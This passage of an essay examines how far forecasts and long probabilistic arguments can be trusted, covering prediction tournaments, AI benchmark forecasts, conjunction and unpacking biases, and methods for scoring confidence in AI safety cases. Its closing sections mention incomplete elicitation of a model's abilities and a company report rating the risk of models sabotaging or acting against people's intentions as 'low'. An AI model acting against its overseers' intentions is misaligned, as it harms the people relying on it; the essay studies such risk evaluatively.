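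Prediction markets also do well. *The knowability of the future* examines about one million settled contracts in twelve domains and finds that events priced at a given probability happened at about that rate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that the researchers found systematic over- or underestimation in some highly consequential areas.

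All of these forecasts concern events that people could check within hours or a few years. The Good Judgment data also cover only 344 outcomes, however many forecasts people made about them, so they are much better evidence for trusting a trained forecaster's 90% estimates than for trusting anyone's 99.9% estimates.

### Moving an average away from 50%

An average of several forecasts is often not confident enough. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain why with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so each forecaster correctly gives a 2/3 chance that the two-headed coin was drawn. If they watched the same flip, 2/3 is also the right combined answer. If they watched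 different flips, the evidence doubles the odds twice, to 4 to 1, so the right answer is 4/5, but the average is still 2/3.

Statisticians therefore "extremize" averages, which means pushing them towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. A common formula is

p′ = pᵃ ÷ [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where p is the average forecast and a is an exponent above 1. This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. An average of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With an exponent of 2.5 the odds become 8.3, and the probability about 89%. An average of 30% falls to about 11%. In the coin example, the right exponent is 2 if the forecasters saw different flips and 1 if they saw the same one.

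Extremizing made the tournament's forecasts more accurate. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) reports that it might lower a group average of 30% to 15% or 10%, which corresponds to exponents of roughly 2 and 2.5. Researchers choose the exponent by testing it on past questions, and a group whose members all read the same newspapers needs a smaller one.

Tetlock's favourite illustration is the meeting at which President Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. In Tetlock's account, published by Edge (2015), their answers ran from about 35% to 95%, with a median of 75%, and Obama called it a coin flip. Suppose instead that ten advisers had all said 70%. If they had all read the same report, Obama should believe 70%. If each had a separate source, such as satellite images or an intercepted message, and all had started at even odds, the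 combined odds would be 2.33¹⁰, or nearly 5,000 to 1.

Combining evidence from ten sources can justify an extreme probability, but only if the sources are independent. If there is a 10% chance that all ten relied on the same informant, the probability falls from 99.98% to about 97%.

Extremizing restores information lost when forecasts are averaged, so it doesn't justify raising the probability given by a single argument. That probability already reflects all the evidence the author used, and raising it would count the evidence twice. Ten people who each assign 90% to a conclusion after reading the same persuasive essay are also closer to one forecaster than to ten independent ones.

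In the same data, individual forecasts can be overconfident while their average is underconfident. A reader may have good reason to make each expert's forecast a little less extreme, then make the average of the adjusted forecasts more extreme.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to forecast short- and long-term dangers to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI's performance on two sets of exam-style questions (MATH and MMLU), a reading test (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

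| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about one in 32,000, but that figure makes their forecasts look worse than they were, because the outcomes were not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all the scores together, much as one polling error can skew the polls in many states. The table is better evidence that forecasters misjudged one trend than that they are generally overconfident.

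On the other questions, both groups sometimes expected too much change. Superforecasters predicted that devices for removing carbon dioxide from the air would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and specialists predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

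The Forecasting Research Institute now runs regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One round, reported in *Wave 2* (2025), drew answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. In another, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, median forecasts were again low, but the most bullish quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030.

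Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a writer, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he joined the panel that August. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

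Other people did worse. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. By his account, the heads of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

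Todd's title slightly overstates the case. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast was also close on a test of AI research skills, but it was 12.6 points too low on computer use and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at 32 milestones that 352 AI scientists had forecast six years earlier, and judged the timing of the forecasts about right overall. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

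### When the fallback is the mistake

Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty about whether the faster AI progress of 2024 would last. In early 2025, his forecasts were often about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. This amounts to discounting with the earlier shrinkage formula and k at about 0.5, which is what a cautious person should do when two trends look equally plausible. The faster trend continued, so the caution made his forecasts worse.

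A reader who doubts an argument for rapid change usually falls back on things staying much as they are. That can feel like having no opinion, but it may be an extreme one. Take the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad. Suppose someone had offered them an argument, based on the trend in test scores, that put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 50%. Since P(X) can't be less than P(X|A)P(A), anyone who heard it and stayed at 2.3% would have had to give it at most a

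0.023 ÷ 0.5 = 4.6%

chance of being sound. Few arguments about AI in 2022 were good enough to justify being 95% sure that a simple trend would mislead.

Expecting "the familiar" can also mean assuming either that the level of something will stay the same or that its rate of change will. For national borders the two assumptions usually give similar forecasts, but for AI the forecasts diverged within months. Even extending a trend requires a choice of scale. Todd realised late that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so progress that looks negligible at first can be on track for a high score.

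Assuming no change still did well across the tournament as a whole, and it would have done much better than the experts on carbon capture, so these results don't make bold forecasts the safer choice. But the AI questions show that assuming no change also needs evidence. When a quantity has been changing quickly, a reader who puts 2% on continued change should be as ready to defend that figure as someone who says 98%.

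### Events decades away

Very little of this record covers forecasts made more than five years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for old forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score.

A study by Tetlock and colleagues is one of the few exceptions. In 1988 and 1997 they asked small groups, of 13 and 34 people, which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers picked subjects that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of doing well. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better), and at 10 and 25 years they clearly beat a rule of predicting no change. Specialists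 in border disputes had no advantage. Accuracy on both subjects fell as forecasts looked further ahead, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear proliferation.

The result is encouraging but rests on very few events, since only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers by 2022. We also can't tell from the forecasts how well people handle very small probabilities, because 65% of the answers were zero and forecasters had been told to round anything below 5% down to zero. That rounding can matter a great deal over long periods. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, and people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate.

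An event that can happen only once yields a single result, even under a perfect scoring system. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues contrast such events with ordinary hazards, whose risks can be estimated by counting past cases. Americans' annual risk of dying in a flood, for example, is about one in 8 million. A forecaster's record on short-term questions offers little help with long-term risks. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's views on those risks, including human extinction. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 100 years, and nobody can finish scoring those estimates until 2097.

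## Errors from splitting an argument into steps

When a question is too large to judge directly, forecasters often split it into parts, estimate each one and combine the results. They multiply the probabilities if several things must all happen, and do something closer to adding them if any one would be enough. The steps here are events in the world, not steps of reasoning that may each contain a mistake. Splitting a question protects against some well-known errors of judgement but introduces others, which can change the answer by a factor of ten.

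### How people judge combined events

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. The choices suggested that people overestimate the chance that all the events in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will, because their estimates stay too close to the probability of a single event. For instance, seven independent events with a 90% chance each all happen only 48% of the time, so a coin toss is a slightly better bet, even though the 90% makes the series look safer.

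Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, cite several other studies in which people overestimated such combinations. They also demonstrated a more basic error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination to be more likely than one of its parts. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Doctors made the same mistake about symptoms. Given a patient with a blood clot in the lung, most ranked partial paralysis together with shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis. Across five such problems, doctors made the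 error an average of 91% of the time.

Professional forecasters did no better as a group. At a conference in 1982, some of the 115 participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, giving 0.14% on average. Others estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension, giving 0.47% on average. Adding a cause made the story more believable, even though a suspension that follows an invasion is less likely than a suspension for any reason.

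How often people make this error depends heavily on the conditions. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it when they rated Linda's possible jobs on a scale. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) reports that significantly fewer people got the Linda test wrong when they were offered small payments for correct answers. The error rate fell much further when people could consult one another, especially in groups of three. A replication of a related experiment found no conjunction effect for another invented character, James. The fallacy is real, but an 85% error rate is probably far too high for someone who writes an argument over several weeks and shows it to colleagues.

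Asking about each part of a combined claim separately can also reduce errors. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. Among the students, 65% made the error of giving a higher figure for the second question. The error rate fell to 31% when the researchers also asked what percentage of the men were over 55, and to 11% when students answered all three questions as numbers of men out of 100. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that splitting and calculating give "some protection". But the experiment only measured whether answers contradicted each other, so answers of 10% and then 5% would not count as an error even if the true figures were 3% and 2%.

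### Detailed lists and missing branches

People also give an event a higher probability when they see it broken down into cases. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" therefore seems more likely than "death from an accident".

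Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses on the list. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

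Nobody can say which half was nearer the truth about the young woman, but a second experiment produced estimates that could not all be right. Four groups of specialists each estimated the probability of one outcome for a man who had had a heart attack: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. Their averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When the only outcomes were survival or death in hospital, the averages from two groups of medical students added up to 99%. People seem to judge a yes-or-no question fairly consistently, but they become less consistent as the number of cases grows.

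The doctors' study was not an independent replication, because two of its authors had devised the theory. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that probability estimates added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others, so a reader can't correct for unpacking by taking a standard amount off every itemised estimate.

A list can also mislead by leaving things out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. One group saw six main causes and "all other problems", and divided 100 failures among them. Other groups saw a tree with three of the causes missing. They should have put all the failures from the missing causes under "all other problems".

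| Who judged | Causes removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| College students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| College students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Professional mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students who saw the full tree gave "Other" 7.8%, and mechanics who saw it gave 6.0%. When branches were removed, students therefore moved only 16% of the missing failures to "Other" in the first case and 28% in the second, while mechanics moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, but the mechanics had about 15 years' experience and still overlooked most of what was missing. The study included only 29 mechanics.

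A second study by the same team found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, treat the effect as established and test three explanations for it. One is that people don't think of causes they aren't shown, and another involves how much they trust the tree they are given. Either would affect readers of a risk assessment, who rarely know the system as well as a mechanic knows cars.

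### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. He gave each a probability of 50%, and

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

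By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the case to argue against this style of estimate. His main objection was that each probability has to assume that all the earlier stages went well. Silver probably estimated the later stages by picturing the Trump of August 2015, whom he expected to fade, but a Trump who reached those stages would already have won several states and would have different prospects.

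Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either Trump is a strong candidate who passes each stage with probability 90%, or he is a weak one who passes each with probability 10%. Seen from the start, every stage then has a 50% chance, just as Silver said. But the chance of passing all six is

(0.5 × 0.9⁶) + (0.5 × 0.1⁶) ≈ 27%

or 17 times Silver's figure. Once Trump has passed four stages, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the other two is 81%. The most confident election models of 2016 made a similar mistake by allowing too little for polling errors shared between states. If all we know is that each of six events has a 50% chance when considered separately, the chance that all six happen could be anything from zero to 50%.

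van Gelder gives the example of a burglar who has to open ten locks, with a 90% chance of opening each. If the locks are independent, the burglar gets through all ten about 35% of the time, and people usually guess much higher. But anyone who had watched the burglar open nine would expect the tenth to open as well, because the first nine show skill. Some of the overestimation in experiments like Bar-Hillel's may therefore come from a habit that works well outside the laboratory.

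Yudkowsky doubts that people can make this adjustment properly even when they know they should. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes a person's mind much less than seeing it happen.

His next objection is that a stage may not be necessary, because there is often another way to reach the outcome. He did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. If a stage has a 50% chance of success and there is a 40% chance of getting around it when it fails, its effective probability is 70%. Six such stages have a combined probability of 12%, compared with 2% if the alternatives are ignored.

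The third objection is that people prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps. A reader who won't go above 80% for any of ten steps can't give the event more than 11%. If the correct figure for each step were 95%, the event's probability would be 60%. A sceptic is also tempted to keep adding steps.

Yudkowsky thought this especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. The market price in March 2016 implied about 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, and such figures sound rash to someone who has learned that 90% predictions often fail. Discounting every step can do much more harm than discounting only the conclusion. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a probability of 98%, which gives 82% for the whole. A reader who allows a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and would assign 50%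 if it were, arrives at 79%. A reader who makes the same allowance at every step lowers each from 98% to about 93% and arrives at 49%. The second answer is right only if each step has its own separate 10% chance of being flawed.

### Is it a fallacy?

The rule Silver used is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the stages before it. Jeff Kaufman made this point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), after Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the chances of cryonics "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman had listed the ways it could fail and explained in a footnote that he estimated each probability assuming none of the earlier failures had happened. He also knew of no serious alternative to scanning the brain, since he put the chance of reviving a frozen body directly at under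 0.1%. He had hoped for a high answer, because he planned to sign up if the total passed a threshold he had set in advance.

Kaufman accepted two of the criticisms in part. In his first version, several categories of "other" failures added up to 75%, which he later reduced because he thought it too high. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprises and absorb what they would mean. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained why this matters for cryonics, where Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become large and successful, and most of the later obstacles would then be smaller too.

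Kaufman defended the general method by pointing out that businesses routinely predict how many potential customers will buy by multiplying the rates at which people move from one stage to the next. He reports that these predictions do well, and much better than guesses at the overall rate. But a business can count how many of the people who reach each stage complete it, so its rates are automatically conditional and nobody has to imagine anything. Someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project also replied to Yudkowsky, recalling that its top forecasters split questions up "all the time". That is one person's memory, and it doesn't show whether splitting made them accurate, but it does count against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

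One nomination also can't show that 2% was wrong. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50, and people remember this forecast because it failed. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's later view that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Trump's victory was six times as likely under a 12% forecast as under a 2% one, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now be only about 86% confident in the higher one. Yudkowsky also allowed that a low initial probability might not have been crazy. He objected to the 25% for the last two stages, but even there the outcome was only about three times as likely under the market's figure.

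Silver's own account is stronger evidence against the estimate. According to *Nate Silver and predicting Trump* (2016), he wrote that his early figures for Trump were "subjective odds" and, unlike almost every other forecast on his site, did not come from a statistical model. Splitting the estimate into six stages had made these odds look calculated. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) agreed that the lack of a real model was a mistake and said the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time.

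A calculation of this kind is also very sensitive to the probability given to each stage. Six stages at 50% give about 2%, while six at 70% give 12%, close to the figure Silver later preferred. Few people could say with any confidence whether an unfamiliar candidate's chance of surviving "heightened scrutiny" was 50% or 70%.

### Many routes to the same outcome

The opposite error makes an event look too likely. Suppose someone lists ten ways in which a disaster could happen and gives each a 10% chance. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one is

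1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The person may never do this sum, and may say only that things could go wrong in many ways. Bar-Hillel's experiment suggests that people underestimate such totals when they judge by intuition, so doing the sum can be a useful correction. But it has the same weaknesses as Silver's calculation, except that here they can make the estimate too high instead of too low.

Suppose all ten routes need the same condition, such as a war, which has a 20% chance. If it happens, each route leads to disaster with probability 50%, and otherwise none of them can. Each route still has a 10% chance, but the chance of at least one is now just under 20%, and adding more routes can never raise it above 20%. In general, for ten routes at 10% each, the total can be as low as 10%, if all ten describe a single event, or as high as 100%, if no two can happen together.

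Middling numbers inflate this kind of total, because someone reluctant to go below 10% can make almost anything look probable by listing enough routes. If the right figure for each were 3%, ten independent routes would give 26%. Unpacking inflates the total further, since each route seems more likely once somebody has described it. Leaving out a route lowers the total, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that readers won't notice the omission.

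### Checking an estimate made from parts

Most of these errors leave traces that a reader can look for.

1. Write down an estimate for the whole question before looking at the parts, if possible from the record of similar cases.
2. Take the steps in order. For each one, imagine that all the earlier steps have already happened, ask what would best explain that, and consider whether the same explanation makes the next step easier.
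3. Look for a way round every step that the argument treats as necessary. If the argument lists alternative routes, look for a condition that several of them share.
4. Break "everything else" into cases as specific as the named ones before giving it a probability. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend this to doctors as a way to reduce overconfidence.
5. Split the question differently. Merge two stages into one, or estimate the chance that the event doesn't happen. Silver could have asked how often a candidate who had come through the first four stages went on to win. If the answer is far from 25%, at least one of the two 50% figures is wrong.
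6. Work out what the average step would have to be to give the estimate written down at the start. If that figure is 70% and the argument uses 50%, look for evidence that could tell the two apart. Without any, the product deserves little more weight than the first estimate.
7. Discount the final figure once for the chance that the whole argument is flawed. Discount individual steps only for doubts that are specific to them.

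## Discounting the safety cases for AI systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades, and AI companies now publish similar arguments about their models, some well over a hundred pages long. A safety case combines measurements, forecasts and long chains of reasoning, so it can fail in any of the ways they can.

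### From test results to a claim of safety

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot do this harmful thing". Evidence consists of facts such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from smaller claims to a larger one.

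Suppose a company wants to show that its new model lacks the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. From the bottom up, its case might run as follows:

1. The model failed all 20 of its attempts at a simulated break-in.
2. The simulation worked properly, and the testers recorded the results correctly.
3. The testers got the best performance they could out of the model, with good tools, clear instructions and enough time.
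4. The simulated network was no harder to break into than real ones.
5. Therefore the model cannot break into well-defended real networks.
6. The model has no other way to do comparable damage, so it is safe to release as far as cyberattacks are concerned.

The test results are the only direct observation here, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 67% chance of failing all 20 attempts, but someone who ran it 200 times against real networks of the same difficulty would have a 98% chance of getting in at least once. Even if the testing was perfect, 20 straight failures can't rule out a success rate of up to 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

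The other steps depend on judgement. Step 3 is especially hard to check because a model may fail for lack of a tool that an attacker would think to give it. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, so they know what it is supposed to do, whereas AI developers train a model first and discover its abilities afterwards. The model may also change after the company finishes the safety case, through further training, new software around it or an update by its supplier.

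### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during or after mid-air refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the defence ministry's Nimrod team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. The dangerous arrangement of fuel and hot pipes dated from design changes made decades earlier, so a competent analysis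 could have found it.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who already accepted the conclusion treated the argument as paperwork. In terms of the basic formula, they assumed a very low fallback probability, so they saw little reason to care whether the case was sound.

This crash shows that an accepted safety case, even one supported by an independent adviser, can leave most of its hazards unresolved, though a single crash can't show how often accepted cases are wrong. A reader who knows only that a case passed review should ask what the reviewers checked.

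### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety case from confidence in its parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of them in 2017. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), five used Bayesian networks, which link claims by conditional probabilities, and five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' published examples and got implausible answers. They also found little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy in practice.

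Averaging confidence across hazards can greatly overstate the chance that a system is safe. Suppose a system is safe only if engineers have controlled all ten of its hazards, and they are 99% confident about each of nine and 10% confident about the last. The average is about 90%, but the chance that all ten are under control can't be higher than 10%.

Bloomfield and Rushby designed their 2026 method to avoid the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found. It uses Fréchet bounds, which give the highest and lowest possible probability of a combination when nobody knows how its parts are related. If a parent claim needs all of its sub-claims to be true, the bounds are

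1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all true) ≤ lowest confidence in any sub-claim

where the doubt about a sub-claim is 1 minus the confidence in it, and the lower bound stops at zero. In the break-in example, suppose the company is 90% confident that the simulation is realistic, 95% confident that the testers got the model's best performance, and 99% confident that they recorded the results correctly. The doubts add up to 0.16, so confidence in all three lies between 84% and 90%. Multiplying the three, as if they were independent, gives 84.6%, which is close to the bottom of the range. Assuming independence does little harm here.

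Assuming independence can do much more harm when any one of several arguments would be enough to support a claim, as with the tests and proofs earlier. With two such arguments at 90% and 80%, confidence in the claim lies between 90% and 100%, and assuming independence puts it at 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use different calculations depending on how the sub-claims are related, and the user has to judge which one applies.

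Large safety cases create another difficulty because small doubts add up. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) found an average of 110 pieces of evidence in six published cases. If a top claim needed all 110 and each was 99% certain, confidence in the claim would be 33% assuming independence, and could be as low as zero without that assumption. To guarantee 90% confidence, the average doubt about each piece would have to be below one in 1,000. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports the same problem after applying an earlier version of the approach to a cyber inability case. The sub-claims were not fully independent, and confidence could fall towards zero unless the user adjusted it by hand. Such adjustments may be sensible, since real cases contain overlapping evidence, but they let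 the user choose the answer.

A single percentage also hides how much evidence lies behind it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use three numbers for each claim: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour and s against,

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

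Eight favourable observations and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Splitting the uncertainty evenly gives a probability of 90%. With 89 in favour and nine against, the probability is also 90%, but the uncertainty is only 0.02. More testing could therefore change the first estimate much more easily than the second. The user must also state how likely each conclusion is if its premise is false, which gives every step a fallback probability.

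Diemert and Weber estimated how much work three of these methods require for a case with about 360 claims and pieces of evidence. Certus, which they invented, lets users rate claims with words such as "low" and "certain".

| Method | Decisions in the worst case | Decisions in an average case | Hours in an average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
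| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

The hours come from assumptions rather than from watching people use the methods. Diemert and Weber allow five minutes to rate each piece of evidence, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. That may be enough time to confirm that somebody approved a document, but it is not enough to decide whether testers had got the best performance out of an AI model. The comparison suggests that entering the numbers takes a manageable amount of time, but it does not test whether any of the methods gives the right answer.

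### Judging an argument without numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop these calculations, argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement. They would first ask whether the argument is logically sound, which is a yes-or-no question, and assign a probability only if it is. After checking soundness, reviewers should look for defeaters, meaning reasons why a claim might be false, and record how the developers answered each one. They should list doubts that nobody can resolve separately, with their likelihood and consequences.

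Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem of missing topics with an example from Holloway. A teenager, Jon, wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father wants to know that Tim is a safe driver. The case covers four topics: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. All four may be true, but Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether they are enough, and would want data on how safely young men drive. A calculation from the father's confidence in the four topics would not reveal the missing topic.

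Reviewers can also count doubts instead of estimating probabilities. If the developers have resolved eight of ten doubts, the reviewers write 8|10, a notation described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). This does not mean 80% confidence, since the remaining two could be trivial or fatal. The count includes only the doubts that somebody thought of, so a careless team may get a better result than a thorough one.

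The argument for leaving out numbers is strong when a safety case has an obvious flaw. Nobody needed a probability to see that the Nimrod hazards were still open. But Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, and to apply it, someone must decide how small a doubt must be before it stops being credible. If the possible harm is very large, a doubt of 1% may be enough to change the decision, so a reader still needs a rough figure after checking the logic.

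Documents can also look convincing when nobody understands the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the case, predict what would follow from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested real decision-makers.

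### What a small stated risk is worth

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a serious accident from a model at 0.1%. A reader has 90% confidence in the case and thinks the risk would be 5% if the case were wrong. The overall risk is

(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.0059

or 0.59%, nearly six times the stated figure. About 85% of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. The 90% is at the cautious end of the 5% to 10% failure rate suggested earlier for careful arguments that other people have examined, and a new kind of argument about a new kind of system might deserve less.

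| Change to the example | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59% |
| Stated risk falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Confidence in the case rises from 90% to 99% | 0.15% |
| Fallback probability falls from 5% to 0.5% | 0.14% |
| Both of the last two | 0.10% |

As with the software bounds earlier, working on a safety case's weakest assumptions, or limiting the damage if the case is wrong, improves safety far more than lowering the stated risk.

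AI companies rarely publish a number to put into the formula. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk from their company's models acting against people's intentions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for a similar risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. Readers can't tell from a verbal rating like "low" whether it means 0.1% or 1%. If it means 1%, the overall risk in the example becomes 1.4%, and nearly two-thirds of that is already in the safety case's own estimate.

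### When the evidence does not reach the claim

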